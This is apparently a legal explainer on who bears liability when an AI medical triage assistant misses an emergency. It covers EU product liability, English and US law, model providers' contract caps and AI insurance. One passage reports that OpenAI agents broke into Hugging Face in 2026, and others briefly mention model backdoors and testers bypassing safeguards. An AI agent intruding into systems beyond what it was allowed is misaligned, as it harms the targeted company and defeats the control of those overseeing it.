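In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than 100 patients in England had caught hepatitis C from infected blood. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court held the authority liable anyway, because the public had a right to expect uninfected blood, whether or not anyone could have prevented the infection. Later English judges have been more willing to consider what a producer could have avoided. The clinic firm is in a similar position to the authority, since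 it knows that its assistant will miss some emergencies but not which ones.

Testing would save the firm money even if the firm had to compensate every victim. On the earlier figures, a $60,000 programme cuts serious errors from four a year to one, which would reduce annual compensation from $400,000 to $100,000. The patient injured by the one remaining error would lose a negligence claim but might win under strict liability.

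Strict liability also makes causation easier to prove. The patient does not have to show that better testing would have prevented the bad advice. The patient must still show that the defect caused the injury, which means proving that prompt treatment would have helped.

### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date from 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, in which case they count as new. If the clinic firm replaced the model in an assistant it released in 2025, the assistant could come under the new directive.

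The directive settles an old dispute among lawyers by treating software as a product, whether it is an installed program, a cloud service or an AI system. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies selling an AI agent under their own brand count as manufacturers, and the same would be true of a clinic chain that renamed the firm's assistant.

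The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a clinic chain that built its own assistant would be covered even if it never sold it. Merely using someone else's tool is different. For example, Januschewsky (2026) takes the view in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer.

The firm's best argument may be that its assistant supplies information. The recitals to the adopted *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from product liability. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this view in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice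 did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The patient would reply that a newspaper prints the same words for everyone, while the assistant takes in symptoms, sorts them and decides whether to alert a nurse. The recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits that process well. The patient's argument seems stronger, especially where the assistant failed to alert a nurse, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

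### What the patient can claim for

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim for these losses, so the clinic chain could not use the directive to recover income lost while the assistant was switched off.

The new product liability rules do not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. An integrator that builds a tool for moving money therefore faces much less product liability than one that builds a medical assistant. ActuIA contrasts the new rules with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

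Neither a contract nor national law can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person. A clause in the clinic's terms capping compensation at €1,000 would not affect this claim.

### When an assistant is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the expectations of the public, not those of any particular person. It looks at how the manufacturer presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, the needs of its intended users and any relevant safety rules. A later, better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

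Nobody yet knows how courts will apply this to a product that is right 99 times in 100. The patient would say that no one expects a medical assistant to tell a person having a heart attack to wait. The firm would answer that the public cannot expect software to catch every emergency when nurses miss some too. If the assistant misses 0.5% of emergencies and the clinic's nurses miss 1%, the firm has a respectable defence for missing an unusual set of symptoms, but a poor one for missing crushing chest pain and a numb arm.

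One provision that particularly helps the patient requires the court to take account of a product's failure to prevent damage when that is the product's very purpose. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm. The assistant has other purposes, but its urgency flag works much like an alarm.

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the firm from liability, because under the recitals a warning cannot make a defective product safe. The recitals also hold a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

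### Evidence and presumptions

The patient has the burden of proof, but the directive makes it lighter. Once the patient has produced enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the firm to disclose relevant material, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. It can also make the firm compile its records into a form a judge can understand, so handing over 40,000 lines of raw test logs might not be enough.

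Several presumptions then help the patient. The firm can try to rebut any of them.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| The firm failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The firm withholds its emergency test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The assistant lacks logs that the law requires |
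| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect | The assistant tells a patient with textbook heart attack symptoms to rest |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this damage | Causation | Delay worsens a heart attack |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Proof would mean explaining how the model reached its answer |

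The second row connects the directive to the AI Act. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a patient who proves that the firm broke the Act's testing or logging requirements may not need to prove a defect separately. The third row is close to the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt, although the directive's example is an exploding glass bottle.

The last row worries businesses most, because "excessively difficult" is vague. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. For an AI system, the patient has to argue that proof is too difficult but does not have to prove it or explain the technology. The patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and one bad answer out of 200,000 might not be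 enough.

### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer itself knew, so a firm with eight employees cannot defend itself by saying that it doesn't read research papers. This is far stricter than Choi's version of negligence, which does not require a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge methods that few people have adopted.

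The defence also does not cover a known risk. In the blood case, the judge rejected it because doctors already knew that some blood carried the virus, even if they could not detect it in a particular bag. The clinic firm likewise cannot claim that missed emergencies were undiscoverable merely because it could not predict which patient's message would cause the model to fail.

A hidden backdoor in the model is a better candidate for the defence if no method available anywhere could have revealed it. Another is a fault that the model provider knew about and kept secret. The Court of Justice held in 1997, under the old directive, that knowledge counts only if it was accessible, so the firm might have a defence that the provider lacked.

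A firm that runs its product online has to keep up with new knowledge, because the defence covers the whole period in which the product is within the manufacturer's control, and a firm that can still send updates has control. If researchers publish a method in March for finding the fault and the firm ignores it, the defence will probably fail against a claim by a patient injured in September.

For the same reason, the firm cannot avoid liability by proving that the assistant was safe on the day of its release. A kettle manufacturer can use that defence if somebody damaged the kettle later, but the defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control over another company's component if it authorises or consents to the component's supply. The firm agreed to receive the model from the provider, so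 it would probably be liable for a change to the model that it did not know about.

Countries can depart from the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

### When the fault is in the model

A component can be intangible, such as a digital service without which the product would not work. A rented model therefore probably counts as a component even though it stays on the provider's servers. The Cyber Resilience Act's due-diligence duty, by contrast, probably does not cover a model hosted there.

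If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the patient can claim from both manufacturers. However, the component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. The integrator has no matching defence, because it is responsible for the components it put in.

| Why the assistant missed the emergency | Is the firm liable? | Is the model provider liable? |
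|---|---|---|
| The firm told the model to be brief, and it stopped asking questions | Yes | Probably not, because of the design defence |
| The firm left an outdated chest-pain rule in its documents | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The model reassures patients with chest pain in every product | Yes | Probably, if medical use was foreseeable |
| The provider changed the model and made its advice worse | Yes | Probably, on the same condition |

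The table assumes that a court has found the assistant defective. The provider would contest the third row by arguing that a general-purpose model is not defective just because it performs poorly at medical triage. As in negligence, much would depend on whether the provider had advertised medical uses or consistently excluded them.

A defect can also fit more than one row. For example, a model may reassure patients slightly too often, and the firm's instruction to be brief may make the problem much worse. The provider would then have to prove that the defect was attributable to the firm's design, which it could hardly do without knowing the firm's instructions.

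Many leading model providers are outside the EU, in which case the patient can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who may be a convenient defendant.

A developer that supplies an open model outside any commercial activity is not liable for the model's defects, but a firm that builds the model into its assistant is. It is harder to say whether a company is liable when it publishes a free model to attract customers to its paid services, because under the recitals supplying a model can be a commercial activity even if the model is free.

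### Who pays in the end

As in English negligence law, when both companies are liable, either can be required to pay the full amount and then seek a contribution from the other. If a patient wins €500,000 and the firm is insolvent, the patient can collect all of it from the provider. The patient's compensation is not reduced if an outsider, such as a hacker, helped cause the injury, but it may be reduced if the patient was also at fault.

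Under the directive, a small company that supplies software as a component of someone else's product can agree with the product's manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek contribution from it for damages the manufacturer has paid. In EU law, a small company has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting any linked companies.

This waiver helps small suppliers, and the clinic firm usually isn't one. The firm could use the waiver if it sold its triage software to a maker of hospital record systems. When it rents a model from a large provider, the firm is the party that might give up its rights, and this provision does not protect the provider. National law determines whether other terms in their contract could achieve the same result. In either case, the patient can still sue both companies.

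### Which countries have adopted the directive

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Many will be late. Only three had finished when Reed Smith surveyed them in late summer. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the new act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the act applies from 9 December.

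| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Bill before parliament in November, with a proposed start of 1 January 2027 | Sweden |
| Ministry draft only on 4 December | Austria |
| Draft law by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| First steps by late summer | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
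| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries in the last three rows may have advanced their legislation since. The Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the bill, and Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) listed the vote for 25 November.

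The delay matters because a private person generally cannot sue a company directly under a directive that the country has not adopted. If the clinics were in Spain and Spain had no new law, the patient would have to sue under the old law. Spanish judges would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed, and the patient might have a claim against the Spanish state for adopting the directive late.

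The new national laws may also differ, even though member states are not supposed to offer more or less protection than the directive does. Reed Smith finds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use milder wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties". A patient in Stockholm might therefore benefit from a presumption more easily than one in Berlin, unless the Court of Justice objects.

### The fight over the AI Liability Directive

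In 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive, covering claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

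On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability in the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people naturally blame the manufacturer. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

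Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, accused them of living on another planet. She argued that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which have yet to take effect. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also repeatedly called the Act sufficient. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that the members who see gaps include Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group.

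Neither side's main argument quite works. Fines under the AI Act do not compensate an injured patient, and the charger comparison overlooks the new Product Liability Directive, which already treats a defective AI product much like a defective charger. The real gaps appear in cases like the one Stanciuc mentions, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not use the Directive because it is a company and not a person, and an agent still in testing may not have reached the market.

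A revived directive would add little to the clinic's patients' case against the software firm. It would help them more against the clinic chain, which is not the assistant's manufacturer, so they would have to sue it for its own carelessness.

### English law

None of this changes the law in England, because the UK left the EU before the new directive was adopted. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the EU's 1985 rules into British law, still applies. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that English law does not generally treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. The Act covers electricity, but an AI system is not electricity merely because its output travels as electrical signals.

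The result can seem arbitrary. A patient who used the assistant on a phone would need to prove negligence, while one who used it on a check-in kiosk that the firm built for the waiting room might be able to claim under the Act. A London firm that sells its assistant in both Manchester and Munich currently faces strict liability only in Munich. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI.

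### The American rule on component parts

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. On suppliers of components, many courts follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute. The supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm;
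- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the supplier is not liable for what its customers build. The Institute reasons that such liability would force suppliers to inspect products they had no part in designing. Technical advice alone is not substantial participation. The model provider would probably still be protected if its staff answered a few of the clinic firm's emails, but probably not if they spent three months writing the firm's triage instructions.

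European and American rules often produce the same result, but they place the burden of proof on different parties. In the EU, the provider of a defective component must prove that the integrator's design was to blame. In the United States, the patient must prove that the model was defective or that the provider helped to design the assistant, and may have to do so before seeing any of the provider's records.

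Suppliers have another defence against claims that they failed to warn. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's highest court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained air-conditioning technicians of a danger that people in their trade should already know. A model provider could similarly argue that it need not warn engineers that models make things up, because engineers already know this.

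This sophisticated-user defence has limits that matter to integrators. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the same court ruled against a supplier that had sold asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer of asbestos products. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no proof that it knew how much more dangerous this particular type was. By analogy, an integrator's general knowledge that models make mistakes would not excuse a provider that failed to mention that its model tends to dismiss chest pain.

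### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

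The claim against Google matters most to model providers. Garcia alleged that the app's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google and that Google later helped build its models into the app. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app. The judge let Garcia sue Google as a maker of a component part because she had alleged that it participated substantially in the integration. An ordinary provider that rents its model to thousands of customers on standard terms faces much less risk of liability.

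The ruling decided only that the claims could continue, so Garcia never had to prove them. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling's reasoning. Other families had sued by then, and Ramakrishnan lists cases against Character Technologies in Colorado and against OpenAI in California.

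The clinic patient's case would depend heavily on how the lawyers described the defect. A claim that the app's design gave the assistant no reliable way to send an emergency to a nurse fits the ruling better than a claim that the assistant gave bad advice, which sounds like a complaint about the content of a conversation.

### What testing records can still do

Good test results are evidence about the product, but not a defence in themselves. In the EU, the firm can use them to argue that the assistant was as safe as the public had a right to expect, or to rebut a presumption that it was defective. They may matter even more in the United States, because many states treat a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If the firm tested a version that sent every mention of chest pain to a nurse, either side could win the case using the firm's records of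 how many more emergencies that version caught and how many false alarms it raised.

Records also help divide the cost between the companies. To recover money from the provider, the firm needs evidence that the fault was in the model. It could show that the model gave the same dangerous advice under several sets of instructions, or that the advice got worse on the day the provider changed something. The provider will want the firm's records too, to prove that the instructions were to blame.

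The firm should keep these records for a long time. Under the directive, a patient must sue within three years of learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and no later than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The provider will probably have retired the model long before then, and the firm will not be able to rerun the tests, so it must save the model's actual answers.

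In the EU, a firm that avoids testing so that no damaging report exists would be taking a risk. It would have nothing to rebut a presumption with, and from December 2027 the lack of tests could itself create a presumption if the product is high-risk.

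## Contracts and insurance

Negligence and product liability law determine who must compensate an injured patient, but contracts often determine who ultimately pays. The clinic firm has one contract with the clinic chain that buys its assistant and another with the model provider. The chain is a large customer, so it can usually demand changes to its contract. The provider wrote the other contract, which a small firm normally accepts by clicking a button.

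### What three model providers promise

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and does not warrant that their output is accurate. Customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. They must also tell their users to check factual statements independently, which a patient with chest pain is unlikely to do.

OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, warranting that the service would broadly match its documentation. A newer version, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the exclusion of indirect losses and the limit of 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Google Cloud warns in its separate terms for generative AI that the technology may produce inaccurate output.

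All three providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. The table compares the main terms, using OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and November 2026 *Service terms*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty | No warranty of accurate output | Warns of inaccurate output |
| Cap on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Tied to fees; at most $25,000 for preview products |
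| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its data or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its content or prohibited uses | Claims about its data, its application or prohibited uses |
| High-stakes uses | Subject to a separate usage policy | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | No clinical use |
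| Notice of changes | 30 days for new terms; no promise about new models | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before ending a service, with exceptions |
| Limits on testing | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering or bypassing of safety measures | No reverse engineering; no benchmark tests by third parties |

The providers will therefore defend the clinic firm if a publisher sues over copyright, but not if a patient sues over a missed heart attack.

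Model suppliers' rules on medical use could stop the project before it starts. Google Cloud forbids customers to use its generative AI services for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice, so the firm would need a different contract or supplier. OpenAI's terms are less clear. They disclaim diagnosis and treatment but also cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for clinicians. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reached a consumer. The clinic assistant answers patients without such a review, so it would have broken that rule however well it performed in tests.

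### Notice periods and permission to test

The notice terms leave too little time for the testing a medical product needs. Under the May 2025 agreement, an OpenAI customer had five business days after learning of a material reduction in functionality to decide whether to leave. The clinic firm could hardly rerun its emergency cases, have doctors check the answers and find another model in that time. An update that made the medical advice slightly worse also might not count as a reduction in functionality.

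Google's notice period is longer, at 12 months, but it applies when Google discontinues a service. ConductAtlas still lists that period in its summary of the October 2026 terms. Under a 2020 version of the terms, Google Cloud did not have to give notice if it replaced the service with a materially similar one, and a newer model could easily fit that description. The firm should therefore get the retirement date of its pinned version in writing.

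Careful testing can also break a contract. The May 2025 agreement with OpenAI forbids bypassing "safety mitigations", and a security tester who tries to make the assistant ignore its safeguards may be doing that. Google Cloud customers may run their own benchmark tests but may not let a third party run them. The firm could argue that an outside laboratory was testing the finished assistant and not Google's service, but getting written permission first would be safer.

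### A $1.5 million claim and a $20,000 cap

Suppose the firm pays its model provider 10 cents per conversation, or $20,000 a year. The provider changes the model, the assistant tells a patient to wait, and the clinic chain pays the patient $1.5 million. Under its contract with the chain, the firm must reimburse such payments up to $5 million.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| The firm owes the clinic chain | $1,500,000 |
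| The most it can recover under the provider's cap | $20,000 |
| The firm's loss | $1,480,000 |

It is doubtful that the firm could recover even the $20,000, because it must first prove a claim, and a provider that never promised accurate advice may not have breached the contract. If the firm has $2 million and no insurance, it can pay this claim but not a second one of the same size, and the clinic chain would bear most of that second loss.

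The cap is also unrelated to the potential harm. If the provider halved its prices, the firm's maximum recovery would fall to $10,000, although a missed heart attack would do as much harm as before. The cap applies to all of the year's claims combined, so if the same update injured ten patients, the firm would still recover no more than $20,000.

Indemnities can make matters worse. Suppose the patient sues the model provider directly and wins. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer had to cover third-party claims related to its application, and the cap did not apply to that obligation. On a literal reading, OpenAI could make the firm pay even if the fault was in the model. Courts often require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so the firm would have a defense, but it might be expensive to argue.

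The firm can narrow the gap in its contract with the clinic chain by asking for a lower cap on its liability, excluding uses it has not tested, and making the chain responsible for staffing the alert screen. But a $20,000 cap would leave the chain with the loss, and a sensible chain would refuse it.

### Bargaining power

In *Risky Business* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that large developers can use their bargaining power to push liability down the supply chain, onto smaller companies and public bodies that know less about the technology. These organisations then bear a risk they have little ability to reduce.

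The published terms support that argument for customers who accept them unchanged, but a hospital group spending millions of dollars a year can probably negotiate. Providers also have a fair reason to limit their liability, because a company that earns $20,000 from a customer cannot sensibly accept unlimited liability for a customer's product it has never seen.

A higher cap for a few specific failures would be a reasonable compromise. For example, the provider could accept liability of up to $1 million if it hid a known fault or changed a dated version without notice, both of which are within its control. For a high-risk system in the EU, the firm could raise this while negotiating the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires.

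### Terms that courts may refuse to enforce

Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. If its standard terms limit liability for other losses, the limit must be reasonable. Judges consider each side's bargaining strength and which could more easily have insured against the loss.

In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overestimated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000. The courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance and the council had little choice. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap because two experienced businesses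 of similar bargaining power had negotiated the deal.

The clinic firm is more like the council than like Watford Electronics. It may still be unable to use the Act, because Anthropic's terms for British customers apply Irish law and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. The Act does not normally apply to contracts under foreign law, and Ireland has no general equivalent for contracts between businesses.

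The ban on limiting liability for injury also helps the firm less than it seems. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the driver of a hired excavator negligently killed a man. The excavator's owner compensated the widow and then claimed the money under its contract with the company that hired the machine. The Court of Appeal enforced the contract, reasoning that the Act protects victims and leaves businesses free to share the cost among themselves.

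Anthropic's terms choose California law for customers outside Europe. California courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, but not to protect a company that deliberately injures someone. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court confirmed that this exception applies both to clauses that limit damages and to clauses that exclude them.

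None of these caps binds the patient, who never agreed to the provider's terms. If the provider owed the patient a duty of care, it must pay full damages even if it could limit the firm's claim to $20,000. The clinic might put a similar cap in the assistant's terms, which patients accept when they log in, but in the UK the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes such a cap ineffective against a claim for injury caused by negligence.

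### How an insurer could enforce good practice

An insurer that expects to pay for the firm's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. It can begin by asking, in a questionnaire, which model the firm uses, how many emergencies it tested, and what happens when the model changes. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, if the firm gives a false answer and the insurer would have charged twice the premium had it known the truth, the insurer can pay only half the claim, even if the mistake was honest. If the firm lied, the insurer can refuse to pay anything.

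The insurer can also require an outside test before cover begins, exclude uses the firm has not tested, or charge careful firms less. On the earlier figures, a $60,000 testing programme reduces expected losses by $300,000 a year. An insurer that could verify the improvement could cut the premium by up to that amount, and the firm would gain financially from testing. If the insurer couldn't distinguish careful firms from careless ones, both would pay the same premium and neither would save anything by testing.

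### AI exclusions and the uninsured gap

Many insurers have begun by excluding AI risk from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest version for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that create text, so it would include the clinic assistant. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

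An integrator with both professional and general liability insurance can still lack cover for a patient's injury. Professional policies for technology firms typically pay for customers' financial losses but often exclude bodily injury. General liability policies usually cover bodily injury, but not if the insurer has added the AI exclusion. Many policies also exclude liability assumed only by contract, which could include the promise to reimburse the clinic chain and the indemnity for the model provider. The firm should read these exclusions before it signs either contract, and ask its insurer in writing whether the policies would cover a patient's claim over bad advice from the assistant.

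### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell the cover that others exclude. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered insurance for AI performance since 2018. It examines how the developer tested the system, agrees on a level of performance, and pays if the results fall below it. The agreed level works much like an acceptance threshold, except that an outside insurer with money at stake must also accept it.

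Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first assesses a system, and the policy pays out if the system later performs worse than the insurers expected from the assessment. This suits a firm worried about changes to a rented model. It is less useful against a weakness that was there from the start. For example, if an assistant missed 2% of emergencies in the assessment and still misses 2%, its performance has not fallen below what the insurers expected.

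The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to a standard called AIUC-1. The standard requires outside experts to test at least every three months for hostile inputs, harmful output, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. Most integrators test their own systems less often, but testing more often does not make up for using a small sample.

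### Can insurers set the standard?

Supporters of AI insurance often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers backed in the 1890s to test electrical equipment after a series of fires. Insurers were in a strong position because they already paid for fire damage and because the lamps a laboratory tested would stay the same after leaving the factory. A rented model, however, can change while the policy is in force.

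Insurers also have too few claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 300 medical assistants for a year and receives no serious claims. The true rate could be as high as 1% a year, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to tests. If a serious claim costs $1 million, the fair premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to $10,000 per assistant. By the time the insurer has several more years of data, providers will have retired most of the original models.

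A second problem is that one fault in a shared model can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 assistants, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and would face more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years. If every assistant uses the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer could pay nothing for 99 years and then owe $1 billion. Checking each firm's tests would not remove that risk, so an insurer has good reason to limit how many customers it covers on any one model.

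Cyber insurance is a more recent comparison. For years, insurers sold it based on short questionnaires. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require specific precautions, such as a second login step for remote access. Security engineers had long recommended these precautions, and the insurers' requirements made them harder to ignore.

Insurers could do the same for integrators, but they need someone else to define good testing. Their interests also differ from patients'. An insurer saves money by preventing claims that would succeed, so it has little financial reason to demand precautions against injuries whose cause the victims could not prove. A firm can avoid the insurer's demands by going without cover, unless a customer's contract or the law requires it to insure.

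## Codes of practice and technical standards

An insurer, a judge or a clinic could assess the software firm more easily if somebody had written down what careful integrators do. Many organisations have tried, and their documents differ greatly. An ethical code states values for engineers to apply, such as putting public safety first. A management standard describes how a company should organise its work, including who approves a release and who reviews the risks. A testing standard explains how to find out whether a product works. Binding professional rules may contain any of this, and a professional body can punish members who break them.

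### How a code acquires legal force

Courts most often use a code as evidence of reasonable care. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a man fell over a balcony railing that was lower than the British Standard recommended. The Court of Appeal held that British Standards are not binding but are strong evidence of what experts consider sensible. A patient's lawyers could use Singapore's testing guide against the clinic firm in the same way, and the firm could use it in its defence if it had followed the guide. The guide would not be conclusive for either side, because an industry's written standards, like its habits, can be too low.

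A company that adopts a code with high standards and then ignores it may be worse off than one that adopted no code, because a court may judge the company's work against it. An American court measured Ernst & Whinney's work against guidelines the firm had itself adopted.

In the EU, authorities must presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirement it covers, once a reference to the standard has been published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes the reference. A company can comply another way, but it has to show that its method is good enough.

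That presumption does not decide a private claim. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder used stone that swelled and cracked a youth centre in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that the stone's harmonised standard was part of EU law, but that Irish judges applying ordinary sales law did not have to presume the stone was fit for use. A patient could likewise win a negligence claim against a firm that had followed every harmonised standard.

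American courts give a safety rule much more weight once a legislature has made it compulsory. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. A statute required lights, and New York's highest court called their absence "negligence in itself", which counted against his widow's claim. This doctrine, negligence per se, generally applies only if the legislature meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of accident. If a state required AI medical assistants to pass tests under a named standard and a firm skipped them, an injured patient could rely on that breach without having to show what a reasonable firm would have done. English courts treat the breach of a statute as evidence of negligence at most, although a patient may have a separate claim if Parliament intended one.

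A statute can also make compliance with a code a defence. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with a recognised AI risk framework, such as the NIST framework named in the law. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not apply to an injured patient's negligence claim.

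A professional body can enforce a code by disciplining its members, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Software engineers can mostly ignore this threat because they don't need to be members to work.

### What the main codes ask of an integrator

Two American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, adopted the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* in 1999. Under its full version, engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and it has passed appropriate tests. They should also disclose dangers to the public, and managers should not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns.

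An outsider could check who approved the clinic assistant, but would have to decide how much testing was enough before judging whether that person's belief was well founded. Some engineers would be satisfied with a few dozen exam-style questions. The code is more useful inside the firm, where an engineer who wants to delay a release can point to a duty that the manager did not create and cannot waive.

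ACM's Code of Ethics, revised in 2018, calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, the people responsible should reassess them frequently or not deploy the system. That would be a demanding rule for anyone who builds on another company's model, but Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, describes the code's principles as aspirational guidance to help people think, not as rigid rules.

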